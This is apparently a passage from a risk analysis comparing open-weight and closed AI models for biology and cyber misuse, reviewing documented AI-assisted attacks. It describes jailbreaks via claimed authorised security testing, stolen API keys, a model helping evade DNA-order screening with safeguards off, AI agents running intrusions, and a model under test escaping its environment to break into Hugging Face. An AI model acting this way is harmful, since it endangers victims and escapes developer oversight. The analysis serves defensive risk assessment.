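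For now, an analyst can reasonably lower a filtered model's biology baseline for a novice who downloads the model and asks it questions. The reduction should be small for a group with expertise and its own source material.

### How far open-weight models trail in biology

The clearest statement about a biology lag in 2026 comes from the non-profit SaferAI, which tested GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both cyber and biology tasks. "A few months" is too vague to use as a measure of the lag, and it cannot simply be the time between releases, because GPT-5.5 came out less than two months before GLM-5.2.

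If GLM-5.2 was anywhere near the closed models of spring 2026 in biology, it had probably passed ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI had treated as High almost a year earlier. OpenAI chose that rating partly as a precaution, and nobody has published a test of GLM-5.2 against the High threshold. Even so, a developer could no longer reassure the public by showing that its model was weaker than o3.

SaferAI also found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber tests on it. Other closed models have safeguards that are easier to bypass. Researchers at the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks that worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5, according to The Next Web.

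CAISI tested GLM-5.2's biology safeguards in July with a private set of sensitive questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, but fewer than the other Chinese models did. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI scored compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a long, confident but wrong answer would count as a safeguard failure. The results therefore don't show whether the answers would work or how many months GLM-5.2 trails in biology.

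Reflection AI's November report has the widest set of biology scores for open-weight models:

| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Best open-weight model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, version 2 (text only) | Laboratory work with viruses | 21.1% | GLM-5.2 | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with dangerous pathogens | 31% | Beam | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 33% | Kimi K3 | 59.3% |
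| World-Class Biology | Rare expert knowledge | 14% | Kimi K3 | 47.9% |

Closed models score only a little higher than this in virology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives that model about 61% on the second version of the virology test, roughly 3 points more than GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.2 therefore scores around 5 points below GPT-6.2 Astra, even though OpenAI released its model five months later.

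The comparison is rough because two differences in testing could skew it in opposite directions. SecureBio left refused questions out of its score, while Reflection AI counted them as wrong, which may make GLM-5.2 look weaker than it is. SecureBio's chart of the original virology test used the full set of questions, including those with images. If its score for the second version does too, GPT-6.2 Astra had a harder task than the open-weight models, which took only the 107 text questions.

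Converting the 5 points into months would give false precision. With 107 questions, GLM-5.2's score has a standard error of almost 5 points. The two Astra models came out about two and a half months apart and differ by 3 points, so the closed score was rising by a little over a point a month. At that pace, one standard error equals about four months of progress, so the estimated lag could easily range from zero to most of a year.

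SecureBio also found that GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than earlier models on two of its other tests, and saw no clear jump in biological ability. When the best closed models barely improve, an open-weight model can score only slightly lower and still be a long time behind. Hacking scores rose much faster in 2026, so the same gap in points represents far less time.

### Why the cyber lag does not carry over

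AISI estimated that open-weight models trail by four to seven months on cyber, but warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". The biology scores support that caution. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and is far better at building exploits. Yet GLM-5.2 ranked first of the 13 models on the virology test, while GLM-5.3 scored below the 52% that tied Beam for third. A difference of four or five points could be chance, but GLM-5.3 showed no virology gain comparable to its doubling in exploit-building. Kimi K3 was also better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but scored 6 points lower in virology. Developers can improve one skill without the other, so the open-weight lag differs between them.

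ExploitBench uses software to confirm that an exploit works, whereas a virology test confirms only that the model chose the right statements, and someone would still have to do the laboratory work. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists human uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to a model, among the main ways to study misuse. In one such trial, reported in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet.

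Asking participants to write procedures is a test closer to real risk than a quiz, but they did not have to carry the procedures out. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. A lag based on them describes how quickly open-weight models acquire knowledge, but it may be a poor guide to how quickly they make an attack possible.

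Even if the two lags turned out to be equal, the preparation window would help less in biology. A software maker can fix a flaw and send the fix to every user. Firefox's fixes typically reached users in under three weeks, so a window of four to seven months leaves time for several rounds of repairs. Human immune systems can't be updated that way. The first Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast, but they reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome, by which time the same window would have closed.

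Defenders in biology probably have more time than those in cyber between a model's release and its harmful use. A working exploit can do harm within minutes, whereas a biological attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and may fail at any stage. Nobody knows how much longer the delay is, and it would be shortest for the trained groups that are already the most dangerous.

Much useful preparation does not depend on knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose. Governments can stockpile protective equipment, improve ventilation and monitor waste water at any time. They can also require DNA synthesis companies to check orders for dangerous sequences. These measures take years, so a government that waits for closed or open-weight models to score higher on biology tests will start too late.

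A developer can still correct a model's behavior while it controls the weights. SecureBio tested whether an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help someone evade checks on DNA orders. With the system-level classifiers off, the model refused only 2.1% of the requests. Before releasing the model to the public, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all.

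## Which models attackers are known to have used

In most of the best-documented AI-assisted attacks of 2025 and 2026, the attackers used closed models through publicly available services, above all Anthropic's Claude. Investigators found that one lone hacker's main AI tool was an open-weight model, and his automated attacks failed. In the most publicised case, an attack on Taiwan's government, they could not tell which model the attackers used. These cases are a useful check on benchmark scores, but investigators can find misuse of a closed service much more easily than misuse of a privately run open-weight model.

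### Espionage through a public service

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It investigated the campaign for ten days and banned accounts as it found them.

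Anthropic estimated from the pace and volume of requests that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours on getting into a target, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. People still chose the targets and decided when to break in and what data to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up.

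This state-sponsored group used a commercial product, Claude, and hacking tools that anyone can download, even though such groups are among the attackers most likely to get hold of a restricted or stolen model. It got Claude to help by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. Claude's public service was therefore the right baseline for this campaign. But Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so its investigation would not have found a spy using a stolen copy of another company's model.

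### Anthropic's cases up to August 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The hacking cases include these five:

| Attackers | Targets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state spies | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Stole mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African authority |
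| Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Companies in many industries | Stole over a terabyte from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Stole personal data on students and citizens |
| One French-speaking political activist | 42 organisations | Got into at least 14 and stole data on party members and donors |
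| Russian-speaking criminal | About 30 AI companies in four days, after earlier attacks on other industries | Stole AI access keys but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |

All of them used Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. That is better evidence than a lack of news reports, because the company can search its own records. But Fable 5 had been on sale for only a little over two months by the end of August, and Anthropic cannot count misuse it fails to recognise.

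Most of the attacks relied on familiar weaknesses such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. AI mainly supplied labour, letting one person run a campaign that used to need a team. This supports Uren's argument that ordinary hacking does not require a frontier model. Some of the attackers also found new flaws without Mythos. The Chinese-speaking group found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in one month, and the activist broke into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw.

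Account bans were less effective against some of these attackers than against ordinary customers because the attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a paid AI service. The activist worked entirely on stolen keys for a month, and one of the ShinyHunters affiliates used a victim's key for about three weeks. The thief gets free computing power, and the developer's records show the activity under the victim's name. Claude's trained refusals and Anthropic's classifiers still apply, but an analyst who assumes that a banned attacker loses access to closed models will set the baseline too low.

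The Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a pre-release Claude model, and all of them failed. This person had a record of theft and extortion, unlike the Discord group that got into Mythos Preview in April. Criminals as well as spies are evidently looking for a way into restricted models, and one failure is weak evidence of how likely the next attempt is to succeed.

### A lone hacker who relied on DeepSeek

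The clearest case of an attacker choosing an open-weight model comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It studied a Chinese-speaking man in Zhuhai who used a DeepSeek model to find and attack targets by itself. In the session that Unit 42 recovered, from 7 May 2026, the model chose its own targets and switched from one type of software to a more promising one, but it did not break into any of the targets.

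His manual attacks went better. He stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. Across both methods, he attacked more than 460 targets.

Unit 42 thinks the automated attacks only narrowly failed, because they would have worked against systems with weaker settings. That assessment seems generous, since the model had scanned more than 100 systems without finding one it could enter.

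The hacker used DeepSeek's own service rather than a private copy of the model, so DeepSeek could have logged his requests or closed his account, just as Anthropic could with Claude. He connected to DeepSeek directly but sent his traffic to American models through an intermediary to make it harder to trace. This partly fits Saxe's claim that logging deters attackers, if the hacker worried more about American companies' records than Chinese ones.

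He had also tried closed models. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had already disabled an account it believed was his. Unit 42 infers that he settled on the most permissive model. If so, he judged models by how useful they were with their safeguards in place.

But a closed model may have contributed to his successes. He had given Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, access to the folders where he developed exploits, and Unit 42 noticed a correlation between those folders and the attacks that worked. The case shows an open-weight model failing by itself, but because Unit 42 could not recover the Codex conversations, it is unknown whether a closed model helped with the attacks that did harm.

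### The unidentified model in the Taiwan attack

On 12 August 2026 the Israeli security firm Dream described an automated attack on an Asian government, which the *Financial Times* identified as Taiwan's. Over four days in early July, the attackers' AI agents mapped 21 government systems, broke into 85 accounts and took about 2,500 personnel records, according to Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (CNN). On 13 August Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an AI-assisted attack. The ministry described a mixture of manual work and AI agents and said the affected bodies had dealt with the incident, according to Reuters' *Taiwan confirms AI-driven attack after Israeli firm investigation* (2026).

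The agents also scanned Taiwan's nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies for weaknesses, which is much less serious than breaking into them. *The Agentic AI threat cluster*, an overview by the security company Tenable, calls the operation "near-autonomous" because people still chose the targets and built the system.

Researchers could not determine which model was used in a "near-autonomous" AI attack on a government target in Taiwan, according to the technology site Tom's Hardware (2026). The site reports that the attackers built their system on two free agent frameworks, Hermes and OpenClaw. An agent framework is software that gives a model tools and keeps track of a long task. It can work with either a closed or an open-weight model, so using an open-source framework does not show which kind the attackers used. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’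 AI attack on government target in Taiwan* attributes the attack to "open-source artificial intelligence models", but the evidence does not establish this.

Dream may have encouraged the confusion by opening its report, quoted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646*, with the statement that model capability is climbing "on open weights". This remark is about AI in general and does not identify the model used against Taiwan.

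The only clue to which model the attackers used is that they overcame its refusals by presenting the work as an authorised security test. They would have had little need for this pretext if the refusals had already been removed, so the model probably still had some. It could have been a closed model or an unaltered open-weight one. GLM-5.2 is possible, since it had been available to download for 15 days when the attack began, but there is no specific evidence that they used it.

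The attack is also weak evidence of how capable the model was. Tenable reports that it relied on weak passwords and badly configured systems rather than any single known software flaw, so skill at writing exploits may have mattered little. Dream's findings have also not been fully verified by anyone independent. Tenable notes that the suspected link to China rests on Dream's analysis alone, and Dream declined to share its data with Reuters. The Taiwan attack is good evidence that AI agents can steal government data at scale, but it should not count for either baseline until someone identifies the model.

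Tenable argues that the barrier to such attacks has collapsed, because the hacker in Zhuhai built comparable tools alone. But Dream, quoted by CyberScoop, says that a system this effective takes careful adjustment and more work than "just" running a model. The results of the two attacks support Dream, since both used Hermes but only the attack on Taiwan got into its targets automatically. The comparison is rough, however, because the targets were different.

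### An attack by a model under test

In July 2026 an AI agent using an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face. No criminal or spy was behind the break-in, which OpenAI described as a "security incident during model evaluation" in a statement cited in a security advisory from IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. Fortune (2026) reported on 20 July that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and credentials, and that Hugging Face had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. At that point the company did not yet know which model the agent had used.

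One of the seven incidents that Tenable tracked between November 2025 and August 2026 was a frontier model's escape from its test environment. Tenable says that other AI laboratories have reported comparable cases.

Such incidents mean that even an unreleased closed model counts toward attack capability. A model that breaks out during a test can attack even if no attacker has access to it, and access is what analysts normally consider. Developers test models before releasing them and may switch off safeguards to measure their full capability. At that stage, protection comes from the test environment and the staff who monitor it, not from limiting the model to vetted customers. Defenders may also have no time to prepare, because the attack can happen before the developer has announced the model.

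This does not make the strongest unreleased model a sensible baseline for every defender. A runaway test agent has no buyer for stolen data, and its developer can shut it down and help the victim find out what it did. A hospital therefore has far more reason to worry about criminals than about runaway agents. The risk from these agents matters more to AI developers and to companies like Hugging Face, whose systems hold things an agent might use for its task.

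In this incident the attacking model was OpenAI's, and Hugging Face investigated with GLM-5.2, which is downloadable. Comparisons of attack and defence often assume the reverse, that the defender has the better, closed model and the attacker has a downloadable one.

### How the cases came to light

Closed developers can log what people do with their models, and some publish the misuse they find. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware leaves no such log. Outsiders usually learn which model an attacker used only when the attacker makes a mistake:

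| Case | Main model | Access | How investigators found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Claude | Public service | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Five cases stopped by August 2026 | Claude | Accounts and stolen keys | Anthropic's monitoring |
| Hacker studied by OALABS | Claude and GPT-5.2 | Public services | Files he left on a server |
| Hacker in Zhuhai | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's service | His AI agent exposed his files online |
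| Taiwan, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Attackers' files turned up online |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI model | Developer's own test | Disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face |

None of these cases is a confirmed attack with a private copy of an open-weight model, but that is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. Nobody knows what share of each kind of attack investigators find. Suppose, for illustration, that they find half of the attacks made through closed services and one in twenty of those made with private copies. If attackers used the two equally often, there would be ten known closed-model cases for every known open-weight one.

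Victims usually can't tell which model was used against them. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but could not name the model. The security company Trend Micro used leaked conversations between attackers and their AI agent to describe attacks on six Mexican government bodies in the winter of 2025–26. Without that leak, investigators would have had far less evidence of what the AI had done.

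Even attackers can be wrong about which model they used. Anthropic found that a group selling cheap access to Claude was secretly sending its customers' requests to a different model, so a criminal who claimed to have used Claude might never have done so.

Anthropic's openness may also make Claude look more popular with attackers than it is. The company publishes detailed case studies, which it chooses because they are notable or new. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) classified the attacks that Anthropic had investigated over a year, and Verizon used some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. One company's observations of its own customers can therefore end up in statistics about AI-enabled attacks in general.

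The reporting explains only part of attackers' apparent preference for closed models. Criminals steal, resell and pay for access to Claude, which they would have little reason to do if free models worked equally well for them. However, Anthropic's report mostly covers the period before GLM-5.2, and it could not show how many attackers switched afterwards.

The gaps in the evidence matter much less for very large attacks. If criminals with a downloaded model had shut down hospitals or banks across a country, people would have noticed, even if nobody could name the model. The lack of serious attacks that Lambert pointed to in early October is therefore evidence against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but it is little evidence about thefts that could go unnoticed.

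### Which attackers each baseline described

The public versions of closed models were the right baseline for measuring what the Chinese espionage group, the Russian spies, the ShinyHunters affiliates and the political activist could do. Scores measured with the safeguards off would have exaggerated their capabilities, because these attackers had to disguise their requests or work around refusals. Mythos would have been an even less accurate baseline, because Anthropic found no hacker using it.

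In September 2025, the best open-weight model would have been too weak a baseline. The espionage group was using Claude, and in AISI's tests that year's open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind closed ones at hacking. By the summer of 2026, the best open-weight model would have been a closer match. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, and the attackers Anthropic caught were using Opus and smaller Claude models. An analyst who used GLM-5.2 as the baseline might not have been far wrong about the ability of the models those attackers used.

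Of the attackers in these cases, only the hacker in Zhuhai fits an open-weight baseline in both the model he used and its level of capability, and even he may also have used Codex. A baseline would have covered the attack on Hugging Face only if it included models still under test.

Both baselines leave out the attacker's own ability. Talos, the security research group at the network company Cisco, found that an attacker's skill largely determines how much AI helps. Beginners produced working tools that they could not improve, while experts used AI to build effective platforms for breaking into systems. The Zhuhai hacker failed when he left the work to DeepSeek and succeeded when he did it himself, a difference that a model's score would not have shown.
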